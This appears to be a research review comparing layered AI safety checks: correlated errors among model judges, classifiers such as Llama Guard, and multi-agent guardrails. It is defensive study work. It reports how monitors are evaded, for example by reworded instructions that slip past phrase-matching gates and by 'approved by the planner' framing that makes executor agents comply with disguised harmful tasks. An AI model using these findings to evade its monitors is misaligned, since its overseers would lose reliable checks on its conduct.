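joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

ρ = 0:    0.01 + 0   × 0.09 =  1.0%
ρ = 0.5:  0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 =  5.5%
ρ = 1:    0.01 + 1   × 0.09 = 10.0%
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.5, the second checker still stops nearly half of what the first misses, so it is worth having. But a developer who assumed independence would expect 1% of harmful requests to get through instead of 5.5%.

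*SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered safeguards, proves that the rate at which two checkers both miss something can't be higher than the better checker's own miss rate. Adding a second checker that judges the same request and can only block therefore never lets more harm through, though it can add false alarms.

### Blocking, voting and false alarms

The table shows three independent checkers that each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones.

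| Rule for blocking | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 10% | 2% |
| Any one of three may block | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| All three must agree | 27.1% | under 0.001% |

Out of 10,000 harmless requests, one checker would block 200, three checkers that can each block alone would block about 590, and a majority vote of the three would block about 12. The majority vote misses 2.8% of harmful requests, compared with 0.1% when any checker can block, but it still makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single checker.

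When checkers tend to make the same mistakes, adding another one catches fewer extra harmful requests, but it also blocks fewer extra harmless ones. Two independent checkers that each flag 2% of harmless requests would together block just under 4%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their false alarms, they would block about 3%. Two identical checkers would block the same requests as one and cost twice as much to run.

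Calculations like these can be wrong when one layer changes the next layer's input. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, and set four of them to block only 1% of ordinary instructions. They estimated from each safeguard's separate results on harmless test prompts that all seven together would refuse 60% of those prompts, but the actual figure was 83%.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

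Language models may share errors because they are trained on similar text in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the exam answers of hundreds of models. On a set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

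This agreement rate isn't the ρ in the formula, because it doesn't measure how often two models fail on the same question. The rate matters most when one model checks another's answer. If the evaluator would give the same wrong answer as the base model, it will approve that answer. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, model judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves.

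*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias. All nine judges tested gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. An evaluator from another company may therefore become a less independent check as models improve. Neither study measured safety judgements.

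The effect on a vote can be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives:

```
equivalent independent votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2
```

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. As a panel, the nine models scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and on two other sets the best model beat the panel. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. But the same nine judges were also worth only two independent votes on a test of which answer is better.

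Choosing unrelated models helps somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in the random seed used for training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. The average between different models was 0.24, still well above zero. The ten judges in the main test were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that safety judges often give contrasting verdicts on the same input, more so for some safety criteria than for others. Judges that often disagree can still share blind spots, since two judges can differ on many borderline cases yet miss the same harmful ones more often than they would by chance.

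### Two model judges, or one judge and a list of rules

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) contains the most direct test of layered guards. The test uses 1,119 actions that an agent with software tools might propose, 560 of which a guard should block. The guards are four language models and a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. Each guard sees only the proposed action.

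| Pair of guards | Separate miss rates | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang requested Opus 5, but the provider supplied Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches. By the formula above, the two Claude judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.43. In 60 cases one judge caught an action that the other missed, and in 29 cases both missed it. The rules had a higher miss rate than either judge, but Opus and the rules had only a quarter as many joint misses as Opus and Haiku.

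Yang converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two Claude judges in the table, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. All pairs of Claude judges came to 1.2 to 1.3 layers. Pairs that included a judge from DeepSeek, another developer, came to 1.3 to 1.4, while pairing the rules with any one judge gave 1.8 to 2.1.

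The results depend partly on whether a "review" verdict, which passes the decision to a person, counts as a catch. GPT-5.5 often gave this verdict. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions when reviews counted as catches and 9.8% when they counted as misses. A system with no human reviewer gets no protection from these verdicts. When reviews counted as misses, the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.60 for every pair of judges, and between −0.03 and 0.05 for the rules paired with a judge.

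Some of the judges' overlap comes from cases that are hard for any of them. Yang's estimates of this share range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method, so the experiment can't show how much comes from the models' common training. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice without safeguards, success on the two runs had a correlation of 0.62 across the harmful requests. None of their 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from 0.62. Two safeguards can therefore appear to share a weakness only because some harmful requests are easier to get answered.

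The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two of Yang's three collections but 52.9% in the third, which covered cloud accounts and other subjects that the rules weren't written for. An independent layer adds little protection against dangers it doesn't cover. All the actions were fixed in advance, whereas an attacker who can adapt may find cases that every layer misses.

### Which layer stopped the attack?

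A low attack success rate doesn't show whether the added checks stopped any attacks. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) traced each failed attack to whatever stopped it first. The system checks text whenever it passes between the user, the agents, their tools and their memory. Each check, or gate, compares every sentence with 20 known attack phrases and blocks text that is too similar. The comparison uses a small model that converts sentences to numbers. It takes about five milliseconds and doesn't call a language model.

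The table covers 90 attacks hidden in tool results or in stored memory.

| Agents' model | Stopped without the gates | Stopped with the gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure | 54 by Azure's filter, 36 by the model | 32 by the gates, 22 by the filter, 36 by the model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90 by the model | 36 by the gates, 54 by the model |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 by the model | 90 by the gates |
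| Qwen3-4B | 84 by the model, 6 attacks succeeded | 90 by the gates |

With Llama, the gates stopped all 90 attacks but prevented no additional harm, because the model had resisted every one on its own. Counting the attacks that a layer blocks can therefore greatly exaggerate what it adds. The gates could still be useful as a backup if a developer switched to a weaker model. Hossain and colleagues call protection that comes from the model or the provider "borrowed safety", because the developer may lose it after such a change.

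The gates made a much larger difference when the malicious instruction was in the user's own message. They cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 3% with Qwen and from 77% to 10% with Llama. With GPT-5, which had Azure's filter in front, the rate fell from 33% to 17%, but that drop could be chance because there were only 30 attacks per condition.

With the gates in place, attacks that reworded the instruction succeeded 60% of the time against Qwen and 57% against Llama, about as often as with no gates. A guard based on a language model stopped all the reworded attacks on those two models, though 43% still succeeded against GPT-5. A phrase list is fast and predictable, and a language model is better at recognising the same meaning in new words, so a combination might work well, but Hossain's group didn't test one.

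A harmless final answer can also hide a failure earlier in the process. Mia and colleagues tested defences on two small open models and checked planning, memory and tool use as well as the reply. With some defences, the reply was safe but an earlier step remained unsafe. For example, an agent might save a planted instruction to memory and then give a harmless answer. Evaluators that read only the answer will all miss this, however different their models are.

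### When another agent adds risk

The rule that a second checker can't increase misses applies only if both checkers judge the same request. In many systems, one agent rewrites the task before the next one sees it. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner that turns a request into steps and an executor meant to carry them out. Both can refuse, although neither is a dedicated guard.

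The researchers wrote 30 harmful tasks in two versions, one plain and one disguised as routine work, such as a fraudulent transfer presented as a vendor payment with an invoice number. Because they wrote the disguises themselves, the experiment measures how agents respond to a disguise, not how often a planner creates one. The agents used no real tools. The table shows the share of runs in which the executor complied when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the planner.

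| What the executor received | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no planner | 43.3% | 8.9% |
| Disguised request, no planner | 64.4% | 23.3% |
| Planner's response to the disguised request | 41.1% | 27.8% |
| The same, described as approved by the planner | 43.3% | 38.9% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the disguise raised compliance by 21 points and the planner lowered it by 23, so compliance is nearly the same in the first and last rows. Gemini was the safest executor on plain requests, but its compliance rose at every step, making it much less safe in the pipeline. When Gemini was also the planner, compliance reached 75.6%.

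Liu and colleagues attribute the planner's protective effect mainly to its refusals. On plain requests, GPT-4o-mini complied 6.3% of the time after the planner refused and 78.6% of the time after it produced steps. The planner probably refused the most obviously harmful requests, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the steps made the tasks more dangerous. Refusals also account for at most nine points of the 23-point drop in the table, because the planner refused only 8.9% of disguised requests, compared with 46.7% of plain ones. The rest of the drop must have another cause, such as warnings or changes in the planner's steps.

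Those refusal rates also show that one cause can weaken two layers at once. The disguise made the planner much less likely to refuse and the executor more likely to comply. A developer who measured both agents on plain requests and multiplied the results would greatly overestimate the pipeline's safety.

An approval message can effectively remove a layer of checking by telling the second agent that it doesn't need to check. In a separate test, Liu's group replaced the statement that the planner had validated the task with an instruction to evaluate it independently. Compliance with disguised harmful tasks fell from 60.0% to 13.3% with GPT-4o-mini and from 60.0% to 23.3% with a DeepSeek model. The change is easy to make, but the group reported its effect only on these harmful tasks, so the results don't show whether it would cause needless refusals.

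The exact compliance rates are uncertain because GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs, and its rates were 13 to 28 percentage points higher than those from two other judges. The effect of the disguise is more reliable. Over a combined set of 114 tasks, it raised compliance by 16 points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and by 24 for DeepSeek, but made almost no difference for Claude Haiku 4.5. The effect of the whole pipeline was much less consistent. On the 84 tasks adapted from other benchmarks, only Gemini complied significantly more often in the pipeline than on its own.

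### Choosing a checker that adds something

Running a checker on a different underlying model is the easiest remedy, but there is only modest evidence that it helps. Models from one family tend to share more errors, so an evaluator should probably not run on the same model as the agent it checks. However, Yang found almost no advantage in pairing judges from different developers, and RADAR's panel gained more from assigning roles than from mixing four models.

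Giving checkers different information has better support when harmful text can enter at several points. After Hossain's group removed the gate that reads the user's message, the success rate of attacks in that message rose from 3% to 73% with Qwen and from 10% to 77% with Llama. The later gates didn't make up for the missing one. An evaluator that reads only the final answer can also miss damage done in memory or through a tool. None of these studies measured whether two model judges make less similar errors when each sees different evidence, so this remedy is less certain for ordinary chat.

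Checks that don't rely on a language model have the strongest evidence. Yang's rules failed on different cases from the judges, although both read the same text, and SENTINEL's formal checks found hazards in many of the unsafe runs that its model judge missed or misdiagnosed. Yang detected no correlation between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, but had too few joint misses to establish independence. These checks work only for dangers that someone has described precisely, so they can't replace a judge that understands new wording.

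A checker's accuracy alone is a poor guide to its value in a stack. Yang added either a fourth judge or the rule layer to each possible group of three judges. With reviews counted as misses, the rule layer caught 86 dangerous actions that the groups had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22. Yang then added a set of cloud-security rules, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught no more of the actions that the groups of three had missed.

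## How do these systems compare with a single safety classifier in protection, false alarms and cost?

A developer who wants an outside check can use a safety classifier instead of a team of agents, labeling a request or an answer with one short model call. AutoDefense, AegisLLM and WaltzRL each defended against attacks at least as well as a version of Llama Guard, and AegisLLM and WaltzRL also refused fewer harmless requests. But these studies used Llama Guard without further training, and about an hour of training can improve such a classifier a lot.

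### From Llama Guard to Constitutional Classifiers

Llama Guard, which Meta trained on labelled prompts and answers, takes a list of forbidden categories followed by the text to check. It outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. An operator can edit the list, though the classifier is probably most reliable on the categories it was trained with.

The short output keeps computing time down. A language model processes its whole input in one pass but generates its output one token at a time, so a checker that outputs a single word finishes long before one that outputs a paragraph of analysis.

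Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, presented in early 2025, are trained on example prompts and answers that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The examples include translations and jailbreaks. One classifier screens the user's input, and another scores the answer while the base model is writing it. Anthropic reported that testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

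The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), runs a low-compute check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more compute. The first check can be a probe, a very small classifier that reads the base model's internal activity. The system also judges each answer together with the conversation, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. Anthropic reports that the system uses 40 times less compute than a single large classifier reading every exchange, refuses 0.05% of real traffic, and gave strong protection during 1,700 hours of attacks.

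That refusal rate is lower than the one Jordan found on OR-Bench-Hard, where the classifier in front of Claude Opus 5 stopped 17.4% of the harmless prompts. But those prompts were chosen to look harmful, and few ordinary requests resemble them. The two figures may also describe different classifiers.

### Three tests against Llama Guard

None of the three agent studies below compared its system with Anthropic's classifiers. Each used a different version of Llama Guard and a different test, so the results in the table are comparable only within the same study.

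| Study and base model | Protection | Result against attacks | Harmless items refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDefense, GPT-3.5 | Llama Guard | 21.28% attack success | described only as low |
| AutoDefense, GPT-3.5 | three agents | 7.95% attack success | 6.76% |
| AegisLLM, Llama-3-8B | Llama Guard 3 | StrongREJECT score of 0.039 | 13.9% |
| AegisLLM, Llama-3-8B | AegisLLM | StrongREJECT score of 0.038 | 7.9% |
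| WaltzRL, untrained Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Guard 4 | 9.0% attack success | 29.8% |
| WaltzRL, singly trained Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Guard 4 | 5.3% attack success | 14.9% |
| WaltzRL, jointly trained pair | feedback agent | 3.7% attack success | 7.6% |

AutoDefense has the largest advantage over a single classifier in protecting against attacks. On a second jailbreak, aimed at Vicuna-13B, attack success was 24.81% with Llama Guard and 5.38% with three AutoDefense agents. But the agents and Llama Guard may have applied different rules, since Zeng and colleagues gave the agents OpenAI's content policy, while Llama Guard has its own categories. OpenAI's moderation classifier barely helped, lowering attack success from 55.74% to 53.79%. The test counted answers such as unlicensed investment advice as harmful, and a classifier built to find hate or violence isn't designed to flag them.

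Llama Guard also blocked more attacks when it read the user's prompt along with the answer, which cut attack success from 29.44% to 21.28%. AutoDefense hides the prompt from its agents to protect them from the jailbreak, but for Llama Guard the benefit of the extra context outweighed the risk of exposure.

AegisLLM's advantage is fewer false alarms. Llama Guard 3 raised the base model's rate of full refusals on harmless prompts by 6.8 percentage points, while AegisLLM raised it by only 0.8. However, Cai and colleagues had tuned AegisLLM's prompts on samples from both test sets and had not tuned Llama Guard 3 on them.

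WaltzRL was not trained on any prompts from FORTRESS. On that benchmark, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time with Llama Guard 4 placed after the model trained alone, and 6.2% of the time with WaltzRL. On the harmless half of the set, the over-refusal rate was 9.2% with the classifier and 5.4% with WaltzRL. The classifier therefore came fairly close to WaltzRL in protection on these unfamiliar prompts, and the clearer benefit of revising responses was fewer needless refusals.

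Zhang and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 4 did more damage to the better base model. On the harmless prompts of OR-Bench, it raised over-refusal from 45.3% to 48.7% for the untrained model and from 11.9% to 20.7% for the singly trained one. Part of the reason is that blocking a prompt the model would have refused anyway adds no refusal. But even among the prompts that each model answered, the classifier blocked about 6% for the untrained model and 10% for the trained one:

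```
untrained model:       (48.7 − 45.3) / (100 − 45.3) =  6%
singly trained model:  (20.7 − 11.9) / (100 − 11.9) = 10%
```

The trained model was probably answering riskier-looking questions that the untrained model had refused. If so, a developer who reduces over-refusal will lose more of that gain by adding a blocker.

### Were the classifiers given a fair chance?

In all three studies, the researchers who designed the agent system also chose the classifier and ran the comparison. Llama Guard was a reasonable choice because it is open and widely used, but it may not be the best classifier available. The base models are also old.

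Each study also compares the systems at a single setting. A classifier can give a probability that a text is unsafe, and the operator sets the threshold at which the system blocks it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. A fairer test would adjust the threshold until the classifier had the same false alarm rate as the agents, and then compare attack success. The AutoDefense comparison doesn't allow this because it gives no false alarm rate for Llama Guard.

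Most differences in computation give the agents an advantage over Llama Guard in these comparisons. Llama Guard generates a few tokens, while AutoDefense's agents generate three analyses and WaltzRL's feedback agent generates its reasoning as well as its advice. WaltzRL was also trained with reinforcement learning on 20,000 prompts. Model size is less of an issue, since Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and WaltzRL's feedback agent has 8 billion.

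Training data probably matters most. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on just 1,000 labelled prompts, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. Half the prompts came from the training set of WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and disguised requests, and half from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. The researchers tested several versions on 1,699 prompts from the WildGuardMix test set.

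The paper tests whether a classifier improves if it writes down its reasoning first. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short analysis of each training prompt, pointing out tricks such as role-play, and the classifier learned to write a similar analysis before its verdict. The counts below are calculated from the paper's rates.

| Version of Llama Guard 3 | Harmful prompts missed (of 754) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 945) | Disguised harmful prompts caught |
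|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 254 | 44 | 51.3% |
| Told to reflect, without training | 263 | 45 | 48.7% |
| Trained on labels only | 111 | 98 | 84.5% |
| Trained on labels and reflections | 103 | 142 | 92.1% |

Most of the improvement came from training on labels, which alone cut the missed prompts by more than half. The labels-only version caught all 282 jailbreaks in a separate test, JailbreakBench, while the version with reflection missed five. On WildGuardMix, adding reflections caught eight more harmful prompts but flagged 44 more harmless ones. Reflection helped with disguised requests but caused more false alarms on harmless requests that looked disguised, such as one asking an "editor" to review a controversial academic article.

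The original Llama Guard 3 is therefore a weak baseline for a system whose training or prompt tuning used the same kind of data as the test. AegisLLM's comparison would better show the value of agents if the classifier had been fine-tuned on the same 100 tuning examples. *Reflect-Guard* doesn't show that a tuned classifier would win, since its gains come partly from matched data and a single training run. It also reports that the original Llama Guard 3 made 34 false alarms and missed 291 harmful prompts, which doesn't match its main table.

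### A classifier with the reasoning left unwritten

Written reasoning takes time, so researchers have tried to keep its benefits without generating the text. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, start from ARBITER, a classifier in which one model writes the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, then a comparison of the two, and finally a verdict.

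Their new classifier, LR-Guard, replaces the written debate with 32 special tokens at the end of the prompt. Eight stand for the harmless reading, eight for the harmful one and 16 for the comparison. During training, the model's internal state at these tokens learns to resemble ARBITER's state while it writes the corresponding text. LR-Guard processes all 32 in a single pass and then writes a verdict, together with the phrases that make an unsafe prompt unsafe. The time per prompt in milliseconds, on one H100 graphics processor, was:

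| Output | ARBITER, one at a time | LR-Guard, one at a time | ARBITER, batches of 50 | LR-Guard, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 9,360 | 70 | 558 | 25 |
| Verdict and unsafe phrases | 9,821 | 505 | 664 | 61 |

ARBITER writes out its reasoning in both rows. In the second row, leaving out the written reasoning made LR-Guard 19 times as fast when prompts arrived one at a time and 11 times as fast in batches. Even the short list of phrases took LR-Guard more than 400 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues say their 50 to 100 tokens of reflection add negligible computation compared with the base model's answer. That may be true when the answer is long, but the delay is not negligible when a system checks every prompt before the user sees the first word.

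LR-Guard was about as accurate as ARBITER on the WildGuardMix collection. Islam's group measured F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that were right. LR-Guard, trained on WildGuardMix, scored 88.9, compared with 89.1 for ARBITER and 76.8 for Llama Guard 3. But WildGuard, an ordinary classifier also trained on WildGuardMix, scored 88.9 too, so the reasoning added nothing over labels here. When LR-Guard was trained on ToxicChat instead, its WildGuardMix score fell to 73.8, below Llama Guard 3's.

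Reasoning may be more useful on unfamiliar prompts. Among classifiers trained on ToxicChat, one without reasoning scored 67.5 on WildGuardMix, about six points below LR-Guard. This is only weak evidence, because the two classifiers also differ in other ways.

### Guardrails on the same robot

The fairest comparison so far tests a robot rather than a chatbot. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compares six guardrails on the same simulated household robot, with GPT-4o planning its actions. The robot received 300 harmful instructions, such as ones that would start a fire, in versions produced by five kinds of jailbreak. It also received 300 safe instructions.

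Two of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, are trained classifiers, and EMBGuard was built for robots. For the results in the table, both read only the text of the instruction. MADRA uses a group of agents to debate the instruction. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to each action, while RoboSafe uses a language model to reason about each action before the robot carries it out. RoboGuard checks the plan against formal safety rules and can request a new plan.

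| Guardrail | Attacks it never interrupted | Attacks that ended in harm | Time for safe tasks, relative to no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 47.7% | 1.00 |
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% | 1.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 40.0% | 20.1% | about 1 |
| EMBGuard | 33.1% | 19.7% | 0.96 |
| MADRA | 22.1% | 13.4% | 2.67 |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% | 4.45 |

MADRA's debating agents generally protected the robot better than either classifier. Their advantage over Llama Guard was largest when the attacker rewrote the instruction in innocent words. Llama Guard let 67.2% of those attacks pass, compared with 26.7% for MADRA. Llama Guard did better against RoboPAIR, in which another model keeps revising the attack, letting 14.8% pass compared with 22.7% for MADRA.

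MADRA gave more protection but was much slower. MADRA itself took 9.72 seconds per safe task, while every version of the two classifiers took 0.6 seconds or less. The ratios in the table understate this difference because they include the robot's planning and movement, and because a wrongly blocked task ends early. These early endings also explain how EMBGuard could be slightly faster than no guardrail.

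The protection figures aren't enough to compare these systems. RoboSafe blocked 91.0% of the safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11.3% of the safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail. Llama Guard blocked 2.7% of the safe instructions. When Wang and colleagues averaged five scores for protection, usability and speed, Llama Guard applied to the instruction came first and RoboSafe last. The order was the same when DeepSeek-V3.2 planned the robot's actions. But the ranking depends on giving the five scores equal weight, and the owner of a robot that handles knives might reasonably give protection more weight and choose MADRA.

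A classifier's performance also depends on its input. When Llama Guard read the robot's finished plan instead of the instruction, it let slightly more attacks pass and its false alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 21.7%. When it received a picture of the room as well as the instruction, it let 54.5% of attacks pass instead of 40.0%. A picture of an ordinary kitchen probably made the request look more innocent.

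Every guardrail was tested under the same conditions, but those conditions didn't suit all of them equally. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 Vision for conversations about images, not for robots. Some counts are also hard to interpret. RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of attacks, yet harm fell by 24 percentage points, perhaps because the researchers didn't count a request for a new plan as an intervention. RoboPAIR revised its attacks against the robot's planner, not the guardrail, so the benchmark doesn't show how well any of the six guardrails would resist an attacker who had studied that guardrail.

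### Counting calls, seconds and tokens

The number of model calls gives a rough idea of running costs. The counts below include the base model's answer and apply when the check finds nothing wrong.

| System | Calls for an accepted answer | What a problem adds or saves |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading prompt and answer together | 2 | a fixed refusal needs no further call |
| WaltzRL | 2 | a revision adds one |
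| AegisLLM | 3 | a block by the guard saves two, a rejected draft adds at least one |
| AutoDefense with three agents | 4 | a fixed refusal needs no further call |

WaltzRL's average is two calls plus the feedback trigger rate. On AlpacaEval, this gives:

```
before training:  2 + 0.426 = 2.43 calls per request
after training:   2 + 0.067 = 2.07 calls per request
```

On OR-Bench, the trained system still averages 2.43 calls. Zhang and colleagues argue that WaltzRL's delay is similar to that of a safety classifier, but they didn't time it. The number of calls is similar, but WaltzRL generates more text. Its feedback agent writes out its reasoning before the user sees anything, and a revision requires a second complete answer.

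In AutoDefense, the time per answer depends mainly on how much text the agents write in total, according to Zeng and colleagues. Going from one agent to two nearly doubled the time, from 2.81 to 5.53 seconds, while adding a third increased it by only a quarter.

CoopGuard is probably the most expensive design here for ordinary conversation, because all four of its agents run on every message, suspicious or not. Li and colleagues compared the tokens spent by the attacker and the defence, and found that both varied widely with the type of question and jailbreak. They present the ratio between the two as a measure of how much an attack costs the attacker. This makes sense for a defence meant to waste an attacker's time, but the operator also has to pay for the four agents when the user is honest.

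### One million requests

As in the CoopGuard example, most flags are false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives one million requests and 0.1% of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones gives:

```
harmful requests flagged:       1,000 × 90% =   900
harmless requests flagged:    999,000 ×  1% = 9,990
share of flags that are right:  900 / 10,890 = 8.3%
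```

If the classifier blocks everything it flags, it refuses eleven honest users for every attacker it stops. But it clears about 99% of the traffic, so a slower reviewer, such as a panel of agents, needs to read only the 10,890 requests it flagged.

The next table assumes that this reviewer wrongly clears 5% of the harmful requests it reads and wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless ones. The sensitive classifier catches 98% of harmful requests but flags 5% of harmless ones.

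| Arrangement | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests refused | Requests the reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier decides alone | 100 | 9,990 | 0 |
| Classifier flags, reviewer decides | 145 | 999 | 10,890 |
| Sensitive classifier flags, reviewer decides | 69 | 4,995 | 50,930 |

Adding the reviewer removes nine tenths of the needless refusals but lets 45 more harmful requests through, because the reviewer can only clear requests the classifier has flagged. With a more sensitive classifier, the two together make fewer errors of both kinds than the original classifier alone, and the reviewer still reads only about 5% of the traffic.

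The savings are large. As a rough guide, LR-Guard's and ARBITER's speeds for a bare verdict, in batches of 50, can stand in for the classifier and the reviewer:

```
ARBITER reads everything:                    155 hours
LR-Guard reads everything:                     7 hours
LR-Guard first, then ARBITER on 50,930:   7 + 8 = 15 hours
```

These are hours on one graphics processor. The saving would be greater with a panel that takes more processor time than ARBITER. The reviewer would probably make errors more often in practice than on a general test, because the classifier sends it the most confusing requests. The classifier and reviewer may also miss the same attacks, as the Claude judges in Yang's experiment often did.

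A developer could combine this approach with revision: the classifier would approve most answers, and a feedback agent would write advice only for those it flagged. The classifier would also have to flag needless refusals, whereas the ones in these comparisons detect only harm.

### Changing the rules and checking the reasons

An operator can update agents controlled by prompts by rewriting the policy and using it the same day, as the CourtGuard researchers did when they switched to Wikipedia's rules on vandalism. Cai's group describe Llama Guard as inflexible after training, which is partly true, but *Reflect-Guard* needed only 1,000 examples and an hour of training. The harder part is getting good labels for a new rule. The constitution method generates training examples from the written rule, but someone still has to check that they match the rule's meaning. WaltzRL is not much more flexible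 than a classifier, because its agents learned one policy through training.

Agents also leave more text for an auditor to read. A reflector's feedback might explain why an honest request was blocked, which a bare "unsafe" with a category code doesn't do. LR-Guard narrows this difference by reconstructing ARBITER's written reasoning when asked. This takes 2.8 seconds in total for a single prompt, less than a third of ARBITER's time.

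A readable explanation may differ from the real reason for a verdict. LR-Guard decides first, and then a separate part of the model writes the explanation. To test whether the hidden reasoning affects the verdict, Islam and colleagues replaced it with the hidden reasoning from another prompt. When the other prompt had the opposite label, LR-Guard generally became less confident in the right answer. This shows that the hidden reasoning influences the verdict, but it doesn't prove that the reconstructed explanation describes that reasoning correctly. Agents' written reasons may also differ from what led to their verdicts.

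*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is a set of small classifiers for agents that use tools. The classifiers have 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, and the laboratory trained them on about 1,000 records of agents' actions. They read the whole record and identify where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm could follow. The laboratory reports accuracy comparable to GPT-5.4's. In the live version, however, the classifier inspects the record before the agent delivers its final response, which may be too late to stop a harmful action.

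Classifiers have another advantage in chat, where users are used to seeing an answer appear word by word. A classifier such as Anthropic's can score the text as it appears and stop it partway. A reflector normally needs a complete draft, which the system can't show the user while it might still change. For a long answer, the wait for the draft could be more noticeable than the time spent checking it. A system could run a classifier on the answer as it streams and call the reflector only when the classifier stops it, but the user would then see the answer break off and start again.
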